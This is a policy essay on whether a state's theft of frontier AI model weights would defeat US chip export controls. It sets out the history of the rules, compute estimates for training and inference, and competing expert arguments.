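# Weight theft and the effectiveness of AI chip export controls

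## What chip controls restrict and what a stolen model contains

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that licenses sensitive exports, writes the rules, and Japan and the Netherlands apply related limits to the machines that make advanced chips. The policy relies on the fact that only a few factories can make these chips, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a developer needs thousands of them working together to produce a leading model.

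A finished AI model is a computer file, and anyone who copies it has what took its developer months and a great many chips to make. If a foreign intelligence service stole one from an American company, it would have an advanced model despite the chip controls. AI policy specialists disagree about how much the controls would still hold it back, and much of the disagreement is about which chips are needed to run a finished model.

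### Weights and the compute behind them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, turns input text into more text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. They start out arbitrary, so the output is nonsense. During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce that error.

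The weights are the costly part of a model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, explains why. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its operations) and the supporting code. When they do not, a competitor may find it much easier to reconstruct both than to train new weights.

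Leading American developers keep the size of their models secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. For example, its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek stores most of them in one byte each, so the file is roughly 700 gigabytes and fits on a single portable drive.

A model uses compute, meaning quantities of calculation, at three stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word.) DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A rule of thumb converts the tokens into calculation. Each token costs about six operations for every weight that the model applies to it: two for the pass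 that makes the prediction and four for the pass that works out the corrections. V3 applies only 37 billion of its weights to any one token, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

After pre-training, the developer post-trains the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This took 5,000 chip-hours for V3. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025, took another 147,000. That is still under 6% of the chip-hours used for V3's pre-training. The share varies between models, and when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart on which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's figures also leave out the research and failed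 experiments before the final runs, as its technical report acknowledges.

The last stage is inference, the use of the finished model, which takes computation for every token. Inference needs no correcting pass, so the rule of thumb drops to two operations per active weight, or about 74 billion operations per token for V3. That is very little for one token, but the total becomes large when a service handles many. DeepSeek reported that on one day at the end of February 2025, its V3 and R1 services took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion, using an average of 1,814 H800s. That is about 43,500 chip-hours a day. At that rate, the services use as many chip-hours in about two months as all of V3's pre-training did.

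A thief who copies the finished weights therefore skips the first two stages, including all the failed experiments. The third stage still takes as much computing as it would without the theft, and the thief has to find the chips for it.

### Theft, distillation and the public record

Weight theft means copying a developer's unpublished weights without permission. Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using its outputs, which ordinary customers can obtain. Theft of training methods means taking the knowledge of how to build a model, through documents, code or hiring people who have it. The thief must still do the whole training run.

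People often use the word "theft" for the taking of model weights, training know-how and chips alike, but the public evidence for the three is very uneven. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists them as separate things that China may want to steal. As examples of what China is known to have done, it cites programmes to recruit or coerce AI researchers, billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, and accusations by Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic that Chinese developers had trained copies on the outputs of American models. It cites no case of stolen weights.

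Other known incidents fit the same pattern. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files on the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, which would count as methods. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had read internal discussions among OpenAI staff in early 2023 without reaching the systems that hold the models. The weights of Meta's LLaMA did leak in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers, but the leak came from someone with access and no state was involved.

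As of December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. A theft could have happened without being reported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The motive for theft is also growing. Lohn pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which the company had kept from general release. He told the commission that if China wants to know what Mythos can do, it has to steal the model.

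*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professionals looking for easy opportunities, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, for example one with a hundred skilled people, a year and up to $10 million. Level 5 should withstand an operation that such a service treats as a top priority, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to a billion dollars. Nevo and colleagues judged level 5 out of reach at the time, and thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

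The security that developers have described since then falls well short of level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security to a standard it calls ASL-3. Its policy expressly left out of scope state programmes that single the company out, which puts the standard below RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 and recommended level 4 for a model that could automate Google's own AI research, but outsiders cannot tell from a recommendation what the company has in place today. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public listed states, state-sponsored hackers and company insiders among those who might get at its proprietary data and models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. No developer claims in these statements to be safe from a state that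 has made the theft a priority.

### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The controls took effect on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance threshold, or any computer containing one, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The threshold combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which kept the processing speed but slowed the links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on that chip.

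A year later the Bureau closed the gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped link speed from the test and relied on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that period, has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate.

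Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It had about a sixth of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. This made it poor for training but rather good for inference, because memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model runs. In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

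The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and placed the first export control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy chips. Neither the chip licensing nor the weights control had practical effect. Many accounts date the rule's rescission to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. However, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, dates the formal removal of most of the rule, including the weights control, to November 19, 2026.

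US policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed and has more and faster memory. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export the H200 and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. One caps shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reported outside estimates that the cap would allow just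 under a million H200s. In April 2026, however, Lohn told the commission that China had bought none, citing the US commerce secretary.

The newest controls cover chips that never enter China. Chinese companies can rent time on chips in data centres elsewhere, so the rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Bureau also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as an addition, with an exception for preapproved buyers. The list previously covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the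 January policy on the H200. As of December 2026, the rule is in force, and the Bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

### What the controls are for

The effectiveness of these rules has to be judged against their aim, and the official aim has shifted. In October 2022 it was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced computing out of China's weapons design, nuclear programme, intelligence work and surveillance of its own citizens, and it described its limits on Chinese AI as limits on AI for those uses. It later explained in the AI Diffusion Rule that it had controlled "even small quantities" of chips because armed forces and intelligence services could use them.

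By January 2025, officials' concern had shifted to the models themselves. They wanted to lower the risk that China and other countries of concern would obtain the most advanced models or the ability to develop them. A country that steals an advanced model's weights obtains the model immediately. The risk of theft is one reason the Bureau wanted to control weights as well as chips, since stolen weights, unlike chips, "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

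The stated purpose of the November 2026 rule is to restrict training. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes officials who want to hinder companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The Commerce Department's statement, carried in CBS News's *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*, gave a broader aim of preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing.

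Limiting deployment, meaning how many people and machines can use a finished model at once, is the hardest aim to find in official statements and appears mostly in the details of the rules. The Bureau justified its memory controls partly by the memory's importance to inference at scale, and Chinese buyers of H200s must limit their customers' access for inference as well as for training. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the rules since 2022 as a whole as an effort to deny Chinese companies the compute to "develop and deploy" frontier models. That is a fair summary, though none of the rules makes limiting deployment its main purpose.

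The H200 decision does not fit well with these controls. Its cap ties China's purchases to American ones so that China's computing capabilities do not overtake those of the United States, which is a much weaker restriction than keeping advanced chips away from China. Tang and Tran concluded that the US government had never decided whether to cap Chinese AI, slow it, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

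Chip controls may aim to slow China's training, limit its deployment of AI, or deny advanced AI to its military. These aims depend on chips in very different ways. A developer who wants the next model has to train it, a national economy may need to run a model for hundreds of millions of people, and a weapons laboratory may need one for a few hundred specialists. Which of these aims could the controls still achieve if a frontier model's weights were stolen?

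## The case that theft defeats the controls

One answer is that a theft would defeat the controls outright. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, came close to saying so in a late 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He said that training a system may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of gigabytes or terabytes, and anyone who obtains it needs far fewer chips or perhaps none. He wanted developers to secure themselves against states "because this IP leakage completely undermines American export controls".

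His remark summarizes an argument with several steps. Chip controls hold China back mainly by making frontier training too expensive. Training produces a file, and a state that copies the file avoids the expense. That state already owns enough chips to run the model. A determined state can also get past developers' current security. If all of this is true, one successful theft could undo the effect of years of chip controls.

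The statements about the file are technical facts. Whether the state has enough chips is also a factual question, though the answer depends on what it wants to do with the model. The claim about developers' security is a judgement, and so is the word "mainly" in the claim about training.

### What the controls make expensive

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, makes a recent version of the claim about training. It argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but are limited by a shortage of compute. Models have improved for more than a decade as developers used more compute. Better methods also depend on compute, because developers find them by running many experiments. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the policy, but it cites executives at leading Chinese labs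 who name scarce compute as a chief constraint.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that single large training runs cost up to $400 million in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that the controls perhaps triple what Chinese labs pay for compute. If both figures were right and compute were the run's entire cost, the controls would raise its price in China by $800 million, to $1.2 billion. A thief who takes the finished weights would avoid the full amount.

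"Mainly" is the weak point here, because, as Anthropic also wrote, a developer needs compute to serve its customers too.

### The cost of a copy

According to DeepSeek's published figures, training V3 and then turning it into R1 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and produced a file of roughly 700 gigabytes. A thief who copied the file would avoid that training. Over a ten-gigabit connection, a common speed in data centres, the copy would take under ten minutes and use no AI chips. The thief would then need enough chips to hold the model in memory. An H800 has 80 gigabytes, so nine chips would just hold the weights and sixteen would leave some working room. If loading tied up sixteen chips for an hour, it would use 16 chip-hours, or about one part in 175,000 of what training took.

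The difference grows with the size of the training run. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its chips, a run of that size takes about 80 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for five and a half months. (Heim estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 used 20,000 chips.) Even a five-terabyte weight file would take little more than an hour to copy over the same connection. The thief would also need the model's architecture and supporting code, but these are probably far easier to reconstruct than the weights.

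Heim's "IP leakage" covered training methods as well as weights. He called new ideas "compute multipliers" because a developer who learns how to get the same result with half the compute has in effect doubled its stock of chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that stealing the American labs' methods would be worth at least as much to China as a cluster ten times larger. He considered this a much bigger matter than the chip controls.

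His claims about weight theft were more cautious than his reputation suggests. He wrote that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would not help China much without the recipe for building it. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. Even if China were far behind, it could immediately use such a model to develop its successors, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

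That scenario requires chips as well as the stolen weights, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. Aschenbrenner dealt with this partly by forecasting that China might outbuild the United States in data centres. The evidence from 2026 points the other way. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit as large and growing.

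Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. When that period ended in 2026, Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones, by Lohn's estimate. Leaked methods could explain a gap that small, but so could distillation or the Chinese developers' own research.

### Running the copy

The argument depends most on the claim that running a stolen model takes few enough chips for the thief to do it despite the controls. Even if training were very expensive, the weights could be copied in minutes, and no lab could protect them, the controls would still work against a thief who lacked the chips to run the model.

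DeepSeek's figures favour the claim. On the day it reported, DeepSeek served all its users with fewer chips than it had used to pre-train V3. By the rule of thumb for counting operations, pre-training V3 took as much calculation as processing about 44 trillion tokens with the finished model. A weapons laboratory with 300 specialists, each using a million tokens a day, would take about 400 years to use that many. Real chips do worse than the rule suggests, because memory speed slows them down when they generate text, but even if they processed a tenth as many tokens, the same amount of computing would supply the laboratory for about 40 years.

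A thief could also shrink the model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, calls this "take and transfer". Chinese developers would steal an unreleased American model and distil its abilities into smaller, cheaper ones to "bypass U.S. semiconductor export controls". DeepSeek had already distilled its own R1 by training smaller models on its outputs. One of them has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, and solved 73% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, against 80% for R1. The saving was mostly in memory, because R1 applies only slightly more weights to each token than the small model does and so needs only slightly more calculation.

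Distilling from stolen weights would also be easier than distilling from a commercial service. Anthropic says that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models. A developer can close such accounts, but it cannot cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

The strength of this argument depends on how the model is used. Running a model for 300 specialists costs almost nothing, but serving it to the public can cost more within months than training it did, as with DeepSeek's model. The Cipher Brief focuses mainly on the threat from China's military and cyber operations, where the argument is probably strongest. The claim that theft defeats the controls across China's whole economy needs much more evidence about chips.

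### Whether developers can keep a state out

Holders of this view are most confident in their claims about security. Nevo and colleagues had judged their security level 5 to be out of reach. Aschenbrenner reported an unnamed security expert's view that China would probably succeed in a top-priority theft even after a crash programme by the companies, and that getting its chances below ten per cent would take something close to a government project.

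In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government should help secure advanced AI. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, he wrote, while models improve within months. He would leave low-risk models alone, but for the most dangerous ones he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold compares the labs to private nuclear facilities. He mentions export controls only as part of a light-touch policy he rejects, in which American companies innovate quickly while the controls slow China down.

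The Cipher Brief recommends less. It proposes that intelligence agencies warn developers about attempts to steal their models, that federal agencies publish security guidance, and that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure.

Developers have weak reasons to adopt strong security on their own. Aschenbrenner noted that a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind its rivals, even though the country would gain if every company accepted it. Mahmood adds that the damage from a theft falls largely on national security, so companies do not count all of it when they set their budgets. The slowdown may be well above 10%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the LessWrong forum, predicts that state-proof security will slow research "a lot". Heim was more optimistic and thought that some cheap measures would already help.

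By 2026 politicians in both American parties had taken up the warning. In April Mahmood told a House committee that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. The committee's Democrats published his answer in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Two weeks later the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether each could protect its weights. They said that taking weights was less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing "a finished AI product". Banks's office released the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

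At the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to five AI companies that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. Reuters saw the letters, and its story is available in French as Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

The evidence for these warnings is weaker than their tone suggests. Arnold and Mahmood both rely on a report that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025. Arnold cites it for the claim that Chinese intelligence can probably already get at model weights, and Mahmood for the claim that people inside the companies believe states regularly steal them. The senators' letter also cites a report from April 2025. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026, but he had taken confidential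 files rather than a model.

There is some evidence against this case. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested to Heim that the Chinese spying described in American indictments often looks amateurish and driven by quotas, so China may be bad at uncovering OpenAI's secrets. In September 2026 the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of those companies' model development. A company that already had a model's weights would have little reason to distill it on that scale. However, China's intelligence services could hold stolen weights without sharing them with commercial developers.

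The argument, however, requires only that a state could steal weights if it tried hard enough, not that a theft has already happened. Developers have said nothing in public that contradicts this premise.

### Why its advocates keep the controls

Aschenbrenner and The Cipher Brief treat the danger of theft as a reason to secure the labs, so that the controls are worth having. Like Heim, they do not conclude that the United States should stop giving up chip sales for a policy that one theft can cancel. Aschenbrenner called the controls prescient. The Cipher Brief credits them with helping the United States keep its lead, and says that the lead now depends on guarding the models.

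Heim gave a further reason earlier in the same interview, saying that export controls "still matter" as long as pre-training remains important and developers need compute to deploy their models. This is in some tension with his remark about leakage.

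## The case that the controls still bind after a theft

Heim supports keeping the controls because developers need compute to deploy their models. People who think the controls would still bind after a theft start from the same point. A thief avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that running cost per answer. Heim traced the effects of scarce chips through a whole industry, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared the American and Chinese shares of the world's chips.

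### Ord on the cost of each answer

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, started from late-2024 reports in which unnamed staff at leading labs said that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. A shortage of good training text was one possible reason. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It scored higher when it used more inference compute on each question. Ord asked what would follow if pre-training stayed near GPT-4's scale and developers improved their models mainly by letting them think for longer.

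He compares the two kinds of progress with a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

The 0.7 lies within the range of two earlier studies, which found that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. At 0.7, a hundred times more inference, or two orders of magnitude, is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 25 times more. The rule has limits because many techniques for using extra inference stop helping beyond some point.

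The two routes to the same ability need very different amounts of compute per answer. Developers usually divide extra pre-training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so 25 times more pre-training gives a model about five times as large, which takes five times as much compute to run. The model that thinks 100 times longer takes 100 times as much compute for each answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if every task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can do only one hundredth as many tasks.

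Under these conditions, stolen weights save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord took to be falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay for every answer. Ord's formula for a model's lifetime compute, which leaves out constant factors, shows how much that matters:

total ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I.

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the tokens in each answer. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord uses 10¹² weights, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Pre-training then takes 10²⁵ operations, and so does generating ten billion answers. If post-training takes little compute, a thief who wanted ten billion answers would save half the total compute by stealing the model. If each answer were 100 times longer, the theft would save only about 1%.

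Ord also considers the opposite case, in which developers use the extra inference during training. They let a model think at length, train a new model to reach the same results directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. It searched many possible continuations before each move, and training taught the network to predict what the search would find. After 40 days the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord did not know whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, the weights would contain the benefit of that compute, and a thief would get it without having to use the compute.

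### Training runs since Ord wrote

Pre-training did stall in 2025, more or less as Ord had supposed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. It attributes the gains to more compute for reinforcement learning, however, and a thief gets the results of that training along with the weights.

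Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumed it was built on. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, between 63% and 92% of the improvement came from longer answers, and the rest from better answers of the same length. This supports his main case, but the comparison covers only one pair of models from the start of the trend.

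In October 2025 Ord went further in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimating from the slopes of OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference achieves. Scaling up reinforcement learning had added little to total compute while it was a tiny part of training, but with xAI's Grok 4 it had caught up with pre-training. Ord therefore expected longer thinking to be the main way left to improve models with more compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that the methods have probably improved since.

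Pre-training then started to grow again. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as OpenAI's first step up in pre-training since GPT-4.5. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That number may not describe pre-training, since Kan and colleagues found that a similar claim about GPT-5.5 covered only reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

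Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4. That is about 50 times the 10²⁵ that Ord gives for the pre-training behind o3. Developers have not published figures for the newest models, though a commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed about 10²⁷ for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos. Ord's argument depended on the value of stolen weights stagnating or falling, but by 2026 that value was probably rising.

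Models have also needed less inference over time to do a given task. Epoch AI found that a model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a model from December 2025 used 5 million. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. According to OpenAI, Astra beat its predecessor on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks while using substantially fewer output tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that the hardest new tasks still take long chains of work.

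A thief would benefit from only part of that fall in cost. Epoch AI attributes the fall to smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, better software for running models, and cheaper chips. The thief could use the software at once, but would have to train any smaller model itself, and the controls withhold the best new chips.

OpenAI's chip use is a better guide than Ord's hundredfold example to how much computing power a thief would still need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Over that year, it split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. A state that stole OpenAI's models and wanted to serve as many people would therefore still need the equivalent of some 850,000 H100s. The theft would spare it much of the research half, which is far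 more than 1% of the total.

### Heim on users, revenue and AI workers

In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that a company with the chips to serve 1 million users instead of 10 million collects less data for training its next model. It also earns less, so it can buy fewer chips for the next round. It runs fewer experiments and learns less. As AI systems take over research work, a competitor with ten times the compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI "employees".

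In the spring of 2025, Heim predicted in a commentary that RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He thought this would matter less than people feared because export controls constrain a whole industry more than a single training run, just as a manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product but cannot supply a large market. Heim was not responding to the problem of weight theft, but his argument applies to it because it does not depend on China having worse models. Stealing a frontier model would give China the parity that Heim already expected it to reach without theft, but no more chips.

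According to the commentary, the United States has 77% of the world's AI compute and China has 12%. It says the United States could field roughly ten times as many "virtual employees" as China, although those shares give a ratio closer to six.

Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin added in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that deploying models improves them, because developers use a running model to produce training data and refine its reasoning. They therefore wanted the United States to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference. On this view, a thief with few chips would get a good model but struggle to keep it up to date.

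Parts of this argument are weak when the thief is a state. Heim himself said that Chinese subsidies could replace lost revenue, and that some useful AI agents need little compute. A government that wanted to hide the theft might not offer the model to the public, and would then have no users or revenue from it however many chips it owned. The argument about AI workers is stronger because they need no customers, and their number still depends on the chips available to run them.

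In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller questioned whether China was short of chips. Renting AI chips reportedly cost less there than in the United States, and most big Chinese technology companies had not raised their spending as American ones had. Both could mean that demand was low. But this evidence dates from late 2024, and Chinese lab executives have since named compute as a chief constraint.

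### The AI Futures Project on shares of the world's chips

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, China steals American methods and finished weights but still trails by three to six months through 2028. The group defended that lag in *Why America Wins* (2025). It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It forecast similar shares through 2027, after allowing for smuggling and growing production inside China.

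The group argued that progress depends on the compute in a single project, and American chips are spread over many companies. A five-to-one lead in total compute would therefore produce a shorter lag than the ratio might suggest. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. It forecast that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 and put 10% of world compute into one national project, while the leading American company would reach 15 to 20%, or one and a half to two times as much.

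The group considered these assumptions generous to China because they included poor US enforcement of the controls and little pooling of US chips. It gave no calculation for converting the compute ratio into a lag in months.

The group did explain why a stolen model would not make up the difference. When some readers objected that China has more researchers, it replied with its model of automated research. In that model, 1,000 times more researchers, each as good as the best human, speed up progress only 25 times because they have to wait for compute to test their ideas. A thief who ran many copies of a stolen model as researchers would face the same wait.

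Later estimates fit the American part of the forecast better than the Chinese part. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier. That is close to the forecast 15 to 20%. But the 15% forecast for China now looks too high. If China has a fifth of Google's computing power, as in the estimate Mahmood cited, Google would have to own three-quarters of the world total for China to hold 15%.

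The other uncertainty is whether China will pool its chips, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats as the main question. If it does not, the largest Chinese project could be many times smaller than the leading American project.

The lag is hard to check. Lohn's estimate of half a year in 2026 agrees with the forecast, but no weight theft had been confirmed by then. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives much longer lags in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He describes a Chinese plan to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. On those numbers, smuggling and theft together would remove about three years of the lag, and the controls would preserve the rest.

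Whether a lead of a few months is worth having depends on whether the group is right that AI systems will greatly speed up their own development in 2027 and 2028. The group conceded that China would be in a strong position if this happened only in the 2030s. It expected China to be making significant numbers of its own chips by then, though strict enforcement could delay that to the end of the decade.

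### The assumption about volume

All three arguments assume that the thief wants to use the model heavily. Ord makes this condition explicit, saying that running costs dominate if the thief uses the model at "anything like the scale" of today's leading models. Heim's argument concerns millions of users or large numbers of AI workers, and the AI Futures Project considers a national research effort with a tenth of the world's compute.

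Ord's formula can also be applied without that assumption. With his GPT-4 numbers and answers 100 times longer, generating 100 million answers costs as much as pre-training the model. OpenAI, which has about a billion users, could reach that number in a day. A weapons laboratory with a million questions would spend about 1% as much.

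## The case for guarding both, and the case that neither matters much

A government that restricts chips cannot know in advance whether a thief would ask a stolen model a million questions or use it to serve a billion users. Some people conclude that it has to guard both chips and weights, because if either gets out, guarding the other is less useful. Others think both already get out so easily that guarding them will not determine which countries have advanced AI.

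### Chips and weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued for guarding both chips and model weights. A country can get an advanced model by training it or by obtaining the weights, so chip controls would block the first route and weight controls the second. BIS (2025) reasoned that a rival who had a model's architecture and code still could not use it without the weights, and could not produce its own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

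The rule set quotas for chips. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed shut out. Each remaining country, including India, Switzerland and Poland, could receive 790 million TPP in total through 2027, which CSIS converts to about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double that. A company that passed a security review could build up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS set that ceiling about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

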